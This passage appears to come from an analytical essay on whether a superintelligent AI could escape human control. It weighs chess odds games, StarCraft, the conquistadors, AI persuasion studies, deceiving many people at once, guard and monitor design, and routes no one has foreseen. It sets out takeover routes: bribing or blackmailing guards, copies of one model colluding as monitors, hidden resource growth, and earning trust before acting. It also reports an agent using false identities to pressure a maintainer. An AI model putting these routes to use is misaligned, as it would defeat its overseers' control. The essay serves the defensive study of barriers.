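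In biology it would be harder to separate what a model worked out from what people had measured for it. Suppose a laboratory studies a group of enzymes for four years and shares its findings with an AI, which helps to discover what the enzymes do. The AI may well have noticed something the researchers had missed, but its success wouldn't show that it could have made the discovery without their measurements. OpenAI's model also built on earlier work, by Balaban, but a good enough mathematician could have reinvented his techniques by reasoning alone. Nobody yet knows how to calculate reliably what an unstudied enzyme will do in a living cell.

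Computer security is closer to mathematics in this respect, because its experiments run on computers. An AI looking for a flaw in a widely used program can run a copy of it and try thousands of attacks in an afternoon. However, an AI that needs to know whether a drug slows human ageing has to wait for people to age, or find an earlier sign that predicts how they will age. Someone has to check that sign against people who have already grown old.

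## Weighing a weak starting position and opponents who respond

An agent can know a way to reach its goal that breaks no law of physics and needs no further experiments, and still fail because it starts with too few resources or others stop it. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks a superintelligence that tried to conquer the world would be in this position. He makes the case in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, an essay published on his site The Intrinsic Perspective no later than May 2021.

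Hoel doubts that any mind could beat people at everything, because getting better at one kind of problem often means getting worse at another. But he supposes, for the sake of argument, that a machine is 100 times smarter than a human in every field. If it played chess with only its king and pawns against a full set of pieces, even an unpractised player like Hoel would easily beat it.

His next example is StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Hoel argues that as games get more complex they get more chaotic, so numbers and resources matter more and intelligence matters less. He expects a small change to the starting resources to let even a mediocre player beat the machine. Delaying its start by 30 seconds would "probably" be enough for great players to win consistently. Thinking 100 times faster wouldn't prevent its defeat, because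 the game would still run at the same speed.

In Hoel's last game, Conquer the World, a lone agent has to defeat all of humanity. He compares this to starting StarCraft with a single worker on a map already covered with enemy bases, and concludes that no strategy could win consistently.

The chess example shows that some handicaps are too big for any amount of skill to overcome, which hardly anyone disputes. The argument depends more on the StarCraft example, which is supposed to show that small handicaps are enough to defeat a more skilled player, but Hoel cites no test of it. One of his readers also points out that the argument depends heavily on the word "consistently". Humanity would only have to lose once, and Genghis Khan and Alexander the Great got a long way towards conquering the world they knew, though both started as princes.

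### Chess with pieces missing

Chess players have measured how big a handicap superior play can overcome. Volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero, a program far stronger than any human, to play at *odds*, which means starting without one or more of its pieces. A strong club player is rated around 2000, a typical grandmaster 2500 and the best players in the world about 2800. A player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about 76% on average, counting a draw as half a point.

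The volunteers themselves describe many of the games in Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024), *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). The score against Hikaru Nakamura comes from a post by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who tunes the programs (*Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, 2025). The score against Fabiano Caruana comes from a forum thread, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*.

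| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Time for each player | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 15–3 |
| Knight | Caruana, one of the world's best players | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 8.5–0.5 |
| Rook | Nakamura, one of the world's best players | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 44.5–14.5 |
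| Rook | 17 players with ratings from 1900 to 2463 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14–20 |

Between two masters of equal strength, an extra knight usually decides the game. Leela overcomes that disadvantage and larger ones, which is evidence against the idea that a small disadvantage cancels a large lead in skill. Xiong was also the only player to beat the queen-for-knight version over a series, although several other grandmasters tried.

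But the results depend heavily on how much time the human has. Leela played quickly in both the fast games and the 90-minute games, but its score at rook odds corresponded to a rating of about 2909 in the fast games and only 2321 in the 90-minute games. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that at the slow speed an even match would take a human rated about 2400 with an extra rook, or about 2600 with an extra knight. The very best humans should therefore beat it in slow games if they have an extra knight. Grandmaster Awonder Liang's match at knight odds shows the same effect. According to *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), he lost six and drew four of the games at three minutes plus two seconds a move. In the other four, which were apparently slower, he won one and drew three.

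Hoel's handicap is far larger than any in the table. By the usual count, a queen is worth 9 points, and a side with only its king and pawns is missing 31. A pawn that crosses the board can become a queen, so that side could still beat a bad enough player, but Hoel is surely right that an ordinary player would stop it.

### Why a winning position isn't enough

A human with an extra rook can win without brilliant moves, but he has to avoid serious mistakes for a long time. In Jerusalem, nobody who started a rook ahead won with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by a strong chess program, and some players lost with 90 to 92%. Beating the queen-for-knight version took more than 70 moves on average. If a player has a 2% chance of a serious mistake on each move, his chance of getting through 70 moves without one is 0.98^70, or about 24%. If he cuts the risk to 0.5% a move, that chance rises to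 about 70%.

The Jerusalem winners reached simpler positions where less could go wrong. Defenders elsewhere can similarly leave themselves fewer decisions to get right, for example by removing a network connection instead of inspecting everything that passes through it.

Being good at chess didn't automatically make Leela good at playing at odds. Komodo, another program far stronger than any human at normal chess, started a knight down against the grandmaster David Smerdon in 2020 and lost five games out of six. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, Smerdon describes how he kept the last position closed, with the pawns locked together, so the program had no tactics to use.

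An ordinary chess program chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best reply. When it is a piece down, it therefore gives little preference to moves that would confuse a human. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that even Leela's odds versions eventually played worse as they searched further ahead, because their style came to resemble that of normal programs. This happened after about 800 positions for queen odds and about 20,000 for knight odds. The volunteers got much better results from settings that assume a weaker opponent, networks trained to play with missing pieces, and a new search method.

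So the program needed information about the kinds of mistakes people make, and more general thinking could even make it play worse. A superintelligence might work this out, but it would need information about the particular people it faced. Anyone who concluded from Smerdon's match that an extra knight is enough for a grandmaster to win would have been wrong within about five years, at least in fast games.

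Opponents also learn. Xiong had a losing record on his first day and said his earlier practice against the queen-odds version had helped. Another player worked out how to beat the knight-odds version with an old opening line (*Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*).

### From the board to the world

Some differences between chess and the world make success harder for a real agent. Leela's opponents can't unplug it or bring in more pieces, and the organizers forbid them to consult another program. A human with an extra rook and help from another program would almost certainly win, even in a fast game. The odds versions had also played more than a million games by December 2025 and could lose without consequences, whereas an AI trying to take over a company wouldn't be able to fail many times before succeeding.

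Other differences help the agent. A chess player who starts without a rook can't buy another, but an agent in the world might earn money, rent computers or copy itself. StarCraft is a better model in this respect, since both sides build up an economy.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the human's economy doubles every 120 seconds. The machine wastes less, so its economy doubles every 105 seconds, but it starts 30 seconds late. When the machine starts, the human's economy is 19% larger. After four minutes of play the two are equal, and after eight the machine's is about 22% larger.

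A machine that starts late can therefore still win if it can grow faster and survive the first few minutes. A human who understands this will attack early. Hoel also has a point about speed, because a StarCraft worker takes just as long to produce whoever orders it, and the best players already waste very little in their openings. The machine may be able to grow almost no faster than they do, and would then have to make up the difference in battle. Hoel's verdict on the 30-second delay could be right, but it depends on how much better than the best humans anyone could play, which he doesn't estimate.

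### Einstein's cat and the emus

Maciej Cegłowski makes a similar point in his 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. If Einstein tried to put an unwilling cat in a carrier, his intelligence wouldn't help. He would have to use force, and the cat might resist quite effectively. Cegłowski concludes that even an AI with a body might struggle to make people do what it wants.

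Matthew Graves replied for MIRI in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) that Einstein wouldn't need force if he had time to train the cat with rewards. He argued that an AI wouldn't need a body either, since with an internet connection it could trade shares, rent computers or hire somebody to put the cat in the carrier.

Graves is right that the story allows Einstein only one method and very little time. But Einstein also owns the house. He controls the food and the doors, he can try again tomorrow, and the cat can't have him removed. An AI on a company's server starts out more like the cat, because the other side controls the building and the electricity. Neither Einstein's failure nor his eventual success reveals much about that position. (Graves's suggestion also assumes the internet connection, which is exactly what some of the proposed barriers would remove.)

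Cegłowski's other example is the Emu War. In the 1930s, he says, Australian soldiers with machine guns on trucks set out to massacre emus, and the birds scattered, avoided battle and won. He tells the story as a joke and makes the army sound much bigger than it was. By the usual account, Major G. P. W. Meredith went out in November 1932 with two soldiers, two machine guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition. They tried mounting a gun on a truck, but the truck couldn't keep up with the birds. When the army gave up in December, Meredith claimed 986 kills out of perhaps 20,000 emus.

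The government then relied on bounties for dead emus, and hunters claimed more than 57,000 of them in six months of 1934. So the emus defeated a tiny force that used a poor method, and did much worse once people changed the method.

This fits Graves's main reply that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent and adaptive side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. Scientists have also developed a gene that makes male mosquitoes father only sons, who inherit the gene and do the same. If enough of these males breed, there will eventually be too few females to keep the population going.

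The trend is real, but rats and mosquitoes are still widespread after thousands of years of conflict with people. Rats evolved resistance to the poison warfarin within about ten years of its introduction. Unlike these animals, people can study their opponent's plans, so in a conflict with an AI, both sides would learn from each encounter.

The argument also depends on repeated encounters. There may be only one, because operators may delete an AI whose first attempt fails, and people may not get another chance if it succeeds. After a deletion, though, the AI's makers will probably train another, so the encounters would continue. The new system might learn from news reports in its training data how its predecessor was caught, while its makers learn what to look for.

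### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think that arguments about superintelligence are wrong to start from intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they distinguish intelligence from *power*, the ability to modify one's environment. Like Grace, they attribute human power to tools and accumulated knowledge rather than individual brains.

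They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But a capable system becomes dangerous only if it gets power, and they think people can prevent that. They say those who fear superintelligence have given up on keeping power from AI and instead try to give an all-powerful system the right goals.

Their methods come largely from ordinary engineering. Under the rule of *least privilege*, each person or program gets only the access its task requires. Circuit breakers stop a system automatically when it passes a set limit. Operators can make important actions reversible, audit a system before use, and have simpler, more reliable AI systems watch the more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organizations to test a system on minor decisions before trusting it with major ones.

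Narayanan and Kapoor, like Barak and Edelman, stress that people would have AI tools of their own. Defenders can search their own software for flaws and fix them before an attacker finds them, as Google does when it uses language models to improve its automated testing. They can also examine a suspect system's internals, while the system may have much less information about them. Narayanan and Kapoor even deny that AI is more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people acting with its help.

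This last claim is the weakest part. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply by the blogger oliviahelens, objects that the claim is almost true by definition, because any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people using it. In chess, which is a good test, humans with computers once beat computers playing alone, but according to the reply, the human added nothing from about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the human in such a team can do little better than follow the machine, but they treat chess as unusual because speed matters so much there. Still, once people follow a program's advice because they can't improve on it, they are safe only if the program acts in their interest.

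Intelligence and power remain distinct despite this objection. A program that plays perfect chess has no power over its owner's bank account unless somebody gives it the password or it steals the password.

### Whether people will withhold access

According to the same reply, people have already handed over a great deal to AI. Its examples are the widespread use of AI in the American armed forces, the Pentagon's request for unrestricted use of Anthropic's best model for "all lawful purposes", and people who let AI answer their email. Competing companies also have a reason to accept errors if that lets them move faster.

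Scott Alexander made a related argument in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Narayanan and Kapoor had shown that hospitals and courts are slow to adopt new software. Alexander answered that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted, and that they often bypass their institutions. He cited a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week.

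These figures are better evidence of how quickly people adopt AI than of how much power it gains. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan hasn't given it control of the hospital's computers. Alexander's report that AI writes 30% of the code at Microsoft is more worrying, because a hidden flaw in that code could give an AI unauthorized access to the systems that run it.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that poorly controlled AI is bad for business. Among makers of self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and did well, while Cruise had a worse safety record, lost its licence and fell behind. But they admit that this incentive is weaker for social media, where harm is hard to trace to a product. A car crash is obvious, but an AI system that worked well for years while preparing to act against its owners would do no visible harm in the meantime, and its good record would bring it more access.

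Alexander also doubts that defenders can rely on their own tools. In ordinary computer security, people assume that tools such as spam filters aren't working against them. A spy agency can't assume that about its staff, so it checks their loyalty as well as locking the doors. He thinks controls are invaluable while AI is near the human level and give people more time, but that people facing a superintelligence would need to be sure of its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to get better at both deceiving and detecting deception, though nobody knows which will improve faster.

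Rival AI systems might check one another, as firms and countries sometimes do. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that this stops working once the systems are advanced enough to coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, because they could then act almost as one agent. They might all gain from an end to human control. But to act together on that shared interest, they would need some way to communicate and a reason to trust one another, and one system might gain more by reporting the others to people who could reward it.

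The similarity of the systems also matters. Suppose three AI monitors watch another system, and each has a 90% chance of reporting an escape attempt. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail to report an attempt is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they are copies of one model and always behave alike, the chance is 10%, and the second and third monitors add nothing. A company that uses copies of a model to guard that same model may be in this position.

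### What the agent holds, and what it gains by waiting

Judging a particular barrier has to start with a list of what the agent has on the first day: money, computers, passwords, physical equipment, and people or other systems that already do what it asks. The list should leave out anything the agent would have to win first, such as control of other people's computers. It should also reflect how the system's owners will actually use it. An AI locked in a test room has very little, but a year later the same AI may have access to a company's entire network because the company found that useful.

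The agent's chance of success also depends on how fast it can gain resources and how likely its operators are to catch it first. Suppose it needs 1,000 times its starting resources and can secretly double them every month. That takes ten doublings, or ten months. If its operators have a 10% chance of catching it each month, its chance of getting there is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If they raise that monthly risk to 30%, the agent's chance falls to about 3%. But if the agent can double its resources every week, it needs only ten weeks, and its chance at a 10% monthly risk is about 78%.

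The system's owners may also replace it while it waits, but waiting may help it, because people come to trust a system with more when it does its job well. Monitoring can't catch preparations that consist entirely of good work, so someone has to decide in advance how much access even a system with a perfect record should get.

Finally, anyone judging the claim should ask what the opponents will notice and how quickly they can respond. Chess players know at once when they have lost a rook, but a company may not know for months that someone has copied its files. Detection helps only if it leads to action. If an engineer sees a strange login on Monday but can't cut the connection until a committee approves it on Friday, the agent has four more days to work. If the engineer can cut it immediately, and everyone running the same system hears about it that afternoon, the people defending against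 the agent's next attempt will know what it tried.

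## Weighing what an agent can gain through other people

An agent with no hands can still open a door by getting somebody else to open it, but Cegłowski doubts that this would be easy. In the talk on his site Idle Words, he imagines the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking could have spent his whole career studying what motivates cats and still not have talked the cat into it. Cegłowski thinks a new AI would be in a similar position, because it would run on a server and have to achieve its goals by talking to people. He adds that a mind far more intelligent than ours might be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat.

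Graves answers for MIRI that people are much easier to influence than cats. People work with others and act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so an agent can persuade, hire or blackmail them through text alone. Hawking's life supports this reply, since he had carers and assistants, any of whom could have put the cat in the carrier if he had asked.

So an agent can get people to do things it can't do itself, and lacking a body is a poor reason to expect a machine that can communicate with the outside world to fail. But Graves's example is a small, legal job. Someone paid to handle a cat finishes in an hour and has no reason to worry about it afterwards. A takeover might need people to keep helping for months, at growing risk to themselves, without any of them raising the alarm. The agent could replace a helper who quit, but if one called the police, it couldn't take back what they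 had reported. Paying twenty helpers £2,500 a month would also cost £600,000 a year, which the agent would have to earn or steal without its operators noticing.

### Three small armies

The best-known argument that a weak newcomer can win through other people comes from history. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three Spanish and Portuguese commanders who defeated far larger powers in the early sixteenth century.

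| Commander | Own force | Target | Local help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, from 1519 | About 500 men and 13 horses at the start | The Aztec Empire, with several million people | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors at the final siege |
| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 soldiers at the start | The Inca Empire, which was larger still | Some of the Inca generals, and puppet emperors |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, from 1506 | Usually about 1,000 soldiers | The main ports of the Indian Ocean | Allies he won by exploiting local conflicts |

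Cortés came close to failing. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlan, an island city of more than 200,000 people. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his own to arrest him, he defeated it and took the survivors into his army. In 1520 the people of Tenochtitlan besieged him, and he lost many men fighting his way out. He recovered in Tlaxcala, a city hostile to the Aztecs, helped start a general uprising, and returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and his enormous allied army. After the victory the Spaniards broke their treaties with the allies and claimed the whole region.

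Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain only part of this. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left. He guesses, as a self-described non-expert, that the Spaniards and Portuguese were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more practice. The Portuguese had been seizing African ports for over a century, and Pizarro presumably learned from Cortés.

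He infers that an AI wouldn't need godlike technology or the ability to persuade anyone of anything. In the war he imagines, people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers somehow end up as the real rulers.

### Whose victory it was

Historians give the allies a much bigger part. In *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán*, a piece for Oxford University Press, Matthew Restall (2021) puts the Spaniards at less than 1% of the attackers. Kokotajlo's figures give between 0.5% and 1.2%. Most of the other attackers were Nahuas, like the Aztecs, and many had been subjects of the Aztec empire.

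These allies had their own aims and fought only while it suited them. After the defenders captured and executed 68 Spaniards in a battle at the end of June, tens of thousands of the allies went home. They came back in July, when the defenders were retreating. When the city surrendered, the local city-states of Tetzcoco and Tlaxcala were best placed to dominate the region, and the thousand Spaniards were very far from controlling it. Restall dates the end of the conquest to 1547, after another 26 years of campaigns. He traces the legend of an astonishing Spanish triumph to veterans who wrote to promote themselves.

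The story of Peru needs a similar correction. Covey (2019), in *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca*, complains that popular books treat Pizarro's capture of the Inca emperor as a battle that changed the world, while more careful historians treat it as one moment in a long conquest. By Kokotajlo's own account, Spain didn't fully control the region until 1572, forty years after the capture.

The conquistadors had some large failures, though Kokotajlo says they had few and denies that he picked only the successes. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four survived. Hernando de Soto had been one of Pizarro's captains, so he had the kind of experience that Kokotajlo considers decisive. In 1539 he took more than 600 men into what is now the south-eastern United States and seized chiefs as hostages, much as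 Pizarro had seized the emperor. He conquered nothing, and he and about half of his men died. De Soto found no great empire with a capital to capture and millions of resentful subjects to recruit, which suggests that opportunity mattered at least as much as cunning.

Afonso's success was also less complete than the essay suggests. He took Goa and Malacca, but his attack on Aden failed in 1513. *Myths of military revolution*, a peer-reviewed article, attributes European expansion before the Industrial Revolution partly to local allies, but more to the Europeans' deference to strong non-Western powers. The Europeans often got in by accepting the terms of people who could have thrown them out. An AI in a weak position might do the same by being useful and obedient, which would look exactly like good behaviour.

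### Disease, steel and reinforcements

Several readers of Kokotajlo's essay objected that the conquerors won these wars because of disease. He replies that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had fled their capital, that it struck his allies too, and that it had nothing to do with Afonso's success. Still, the defenders of Tenochtitlan were starving and dying of smallpox during the siege, and Pizarro arrived in the middle of a civil war and an epidemic. Kokotajlo concedes that if disease was important, the lesson is narrower, namely that a moderate advantage combined with general chaos can let a tiny group dominate a large region. Anyone who applies this lesson to an AI should therefore say where the chaos would come from.

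Steel, horses and guns mattered partly because they made the Spaniards worth having as allies. An AI would also need to offer something a human faction wanted. This part of the comparison seems the easiest to accept, since companies and armies already pay for what AI can do.

The Spaniards could also replace their losses. Cortés roughly doubled his army with men who had come for other reasons, and the Spaniards held on in Peru even after a rebel Inca emperor wiped out four columns of reinforcements. An AI with copies elsewhere could also send for help after a defeat, but not one that exists only on its operators' computers.

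I think the corrected history is still uncomfortable for anyone who relies on an AI being weak. The allies could probably have expelled the Spaniards in August 1521, but they had good reasons to keep working with the Spaniards and couldn't know how many more ships would come. People who use an AI against their rivals might face the same problem, because each step could be in their interest until they no longer had the power to stop. But they would know more than the Tlaxcalans did, and they can ask at the start who will hold the passwords and the off-switch if they win, and refuse an alliance that leaves both with the AI.

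### Fourteen minutes with a stranger

Kokotajlo's argument depends on an AI being good at winning people over. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four experiments covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. They registered their plans before collecting the data.

In three of the experiments, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on British policy. They then chatted with a human or an AI that argued for the position, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the results with those of people who had chatted about something non-political.

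| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The human debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and had a strong incentive to try hard, with prizes of up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the AI systems' average.

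The AI's lead seems to come mostly from how much it said. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. It also made fewer checkable factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed people's minds more.

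This matters for anyone designing a barrier, because operators can limit how much an AI writes. A limit of a thousand characters a day would remove the advantage seen in these experiments. The AI could still do harm, since the slowed version did as well as some of the best debaters in the world. A superintelligence might also have better arguments, not just more of them.

In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to the canvassers gave about 7p more, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more.

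In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to "act against their own self-interest". The experiments don't refute this. People sacrifice nothing by changing an opinion about policy. Narayanan and Kapoor had also already objected to an earlier test in which people could give away a £20 bonus, because people often donate to charity without being persuaded. The same objection applies to a £1 bonus.

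But the reason for their prediction now looks weaker. They thought that humans already persuade about as well as anyone can, yet in text, at least, the best humans fell well short of that limit. They could answer that the AI won because it was faster, and that they had always accepted slowness as a human weakness. That is a fair answer about skill, but it doesn't help the person being persuaded, because an agent has no reason to type slowly unless somebody makes it.

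### Keeping someone persuaded

A single conversation does not give an agent lasting control over someone. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

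An agent that talks to the same person every week could renew the effect, but Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether repeated conversations add up. If the effect fades by the same fraction every month, a fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months is a loss of about 17% a month. If a monthly conversation added a full 12.9 points each time, the effect would eventually level off at about 74 points, enough to turn most opponents into supporters. If repetition added nothing, the effect would never exceed 12.9 points. Neither assumption is realistic, and the true figure could be almost anywhere between the two.

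The participants were also strangers who had agreed to chat for pay. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it would be hard to get so much of people's attention outside a paid survey. But a guard whose job is to read an AI's answers would give it that attention. The researchers add that people may respond differently to someone they already know and trust, and that an agent can't persuade anyone it can't reach.

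The biggest difference between the participants and a guard is what they stand to lose. Among participants who began by opposing a policy, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. These people risked nothing by changing their minds. A guard who lets a machine out may lose a job or go to prison, and may die if the warnings about superintelligence are right.

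People can also refuse to act on an argument they can't answer. Cegłowski describes visitors in funny robes who come to the door with an ironclad case that a UFO is about to arrive. A listener who judges the case on its content may be convinced, but could instead look at the robes and conclude that this is a cult. He aims the story at people who worry about superintelligence, but it also applies to a guard, who knows that the argument for opening the door, however brilliant, came from the thing behind it. Refusing isn't easy for everyone, and Cegłowski admits that late-night radio used to convince him that a UFO was about to abduct him on the drive home.

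An agent may not have to persuade people to act against their interests, because it can change those interests. It can offer a guard a bribe large enough to make opening the door profitable, or threaten to harm the guard if the door stays shut. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction doesn't cover hiring or blackmail, both of which Graves mentions alongside persuasion. A barrier that relies on people's self-interest must therefore also keep the agent from getting money or learning its guards' secrets.

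### How many people can an agent deceive?

Deceiving one person in one conversation seems easy. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no connection with whether people felt the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05). False claims also changed opinions about as well as true ones. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent it was testing had used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused.

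Deceiving people gets harder as their number grows, because each of them might notice something and any two might compare what they were told. Suppose each person has a 2% chance of seeing through the deception on their own, and each pair has a 0.1% chance of discovering that their stories don't match.

| People deceived | Pairs who could compare notes | Chance that nobody finds out |
|---|---|---|
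| 5 | 10 | 89% |
| 20 | 190 | 55% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 11% |

The agent could tell everyone the same story, so that comparing notes would reveal nothing. That would raise its chance with 50 people from 11% to 36%. But if one person disproved the story, they could show everyone else that it was false.

The figures also hold only if each person's response is independent of the others', but a story that fools one careful person may well fool the next. The financier Bernard Madoff ran a fraudulent investment business for well over a decade and had about 4,800 client accounts when it collapsed in 2008. The analyst Harry Markopolos had been warning the American regulator since 2000, but the regulator didn't stop the fraud. It ended when clients asked for more money than Madoff had. A deception on that scale can evidently last for years if the victims are content and nobody acts on warnings.

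An agent may not need to lie to most of its helpers. Most of the people who worked on the Manhattan Project didn't know they were helping to build a bomb. They had ordinary jobs, and their employers told them not to ask. But the project had an army to guard its secrets, and Soviet spies still obtained them.

Defenders of the practical claim reply that an agent might need only a few people. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group could seize power, lists weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking among the tasks advanced AI could do for such a group. The report is about people using AI, but its reasoning also applies to an AI that relies on human helpers. The AI would need no human help with jobs that machines can do, and other AI systems might side with it too. Today the agent would still need a great many people, if only to keep the power stations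 running, but they would not have to know they were working for it.

How many people an AI must win over depends largely on how the defenders control access. Suppose an AI has ten guards, and each has a 5% chance of giving in to it. If any one of them can open the door alone, the chance that it opens is about 40%. If two have to open it together, the chance is about 9%, and if all ten have to agree, it is practically zero. Adding guards without raising the number needed to open the door therefore makes an escape more likely.

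But ten people who read the same message may all fall for it. It would be safer to give the second key to someone who never sees what the AI writes and who opens the door only for reasons he can check himself.

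## Weighing routes that nobody has thought of

People guarding an AI can check only the routes that somebody has thought of. They might show that one plan breaks a law of physics, that another needs years of experiments, and that a third depends on a guard who never sees the AI's messages. The AI may still do something that isn't on their list. Critics of the practical claim have trouble answering this argument because there is no specific plan to find fault with.

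### Knowing who will win without knowing how

The argument usually starts from chess and Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play as well as it did by making that move. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* points out that its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its exact moves to build a program that played better than they did. They still knew that it would play to win, and they could be surer of how a game would end than of any move in it.

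Yudkowsky named this state of mind after Vinge, who ran into the problem when he tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story and told him that nobody else could write it either.

A sceptic may suspect that "it will win, but I can't say how" expresses only ignorance. Yudkowsky raises the same suspicion in *Belief in Intelligence*. He is too weak a chess player to tell Kasparov from an ordinary grandmaster, so in any position he would guess the same move for both. It is then unclear what he believes about Kasparov that he doesn't also believe about the grandmaster.

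Arbital helps answer this with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players, yet you expect to do far worse against Deep Blue. A surprising move from Deep Blue probably has a strength you missed, so you are worse off than you thought, while a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

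So if you believe an opponent is intelligent, you can predict that its surprises will tend to go against you. Defenders of the practical claim say the same about a superintelligence. They compare demanding to hear its plan to demanding that a beginner write out the moves that will beat him.

### Closing one route at a time

The other half of the argument concerns what happens after people block the routes they know about. Suppose an agent considers plan X the best, and its programmers add a penalty that rules X out. According to Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, the agent may well choose next the plan most like X that the penalty doesn't cover.

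In the page's example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As it gets cleverer, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers penalize that, so it switches to cocaine. They penalize every prohibited drug, so it considers inventing a new one. They forbid it to drug people by force, so it considers building a separate machine or paying humans to do it, and then advertising heroin to the public. Each patch works until the AI is clever enough to see another option. By the time it thinks of altering people's brains directly, the programmers can no longer edit its goals.

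An agent can find a route that nobody has thought of only if it keeps searching for whatever serves its goal, and the domain is too rich for anyone to list every plan close to the blocked one. Noughts and crosses is simple enough that, if an agent won't play in the centre, we can check that no other square serves almost the same purpose.

The example is about rules written into an AI's goals. The AI gets round a penalty by finding an act that the wording misses, but a physical barrier, such as a missing network cable, doesn't depend on wording. An agent can still search for a way round it in the same way. If it finds no cable, it can consider the power line, the memory stick and the technician.

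Arbital recommends listing what an AI may do instead of what it may not. British drug law made a similar change. For years the government banned "legal highs" as they appeared, and chemists altered the molecules to get round each ban. Since 2016 the law has banned the supply of almost all psychoactive substances, with exceptions such as alcohol, caffeine and medicines. Sellers can no longer get round the law by inventing a new molecule, and shops have largely stopped selling legal highs openly, though street dealers took over some of the trade illegally.

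The argument from unforeseen routes is therefore much stronger against some barriers than others. A filter that removes dangerous messages works only if its designers anticipate what a dangerous message looks like, but a device that passes only "yes" or "no" also stops messages that nobody has imagined. The AI might still lie, or send a signal through the time it takes to answer, but the designers can prevent timing signals by releasing every answer at noon.

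A commenter listed as Paul on the Arbital page agrees with most of the page but thinks it counts only against particular designs. He doubts that reasonable researchers will tell a system to maximize something and then patch its worst ideas, because that approach "looks totally doomed". Yudkowsky replied that he expects Paul's preferred designs to end up searching for the maximum of something too. The dispute matters for judging a barrier because it bears on whether the system behind it will keep searching for other routes after people block its first choice.

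### What the beginner knows about chess

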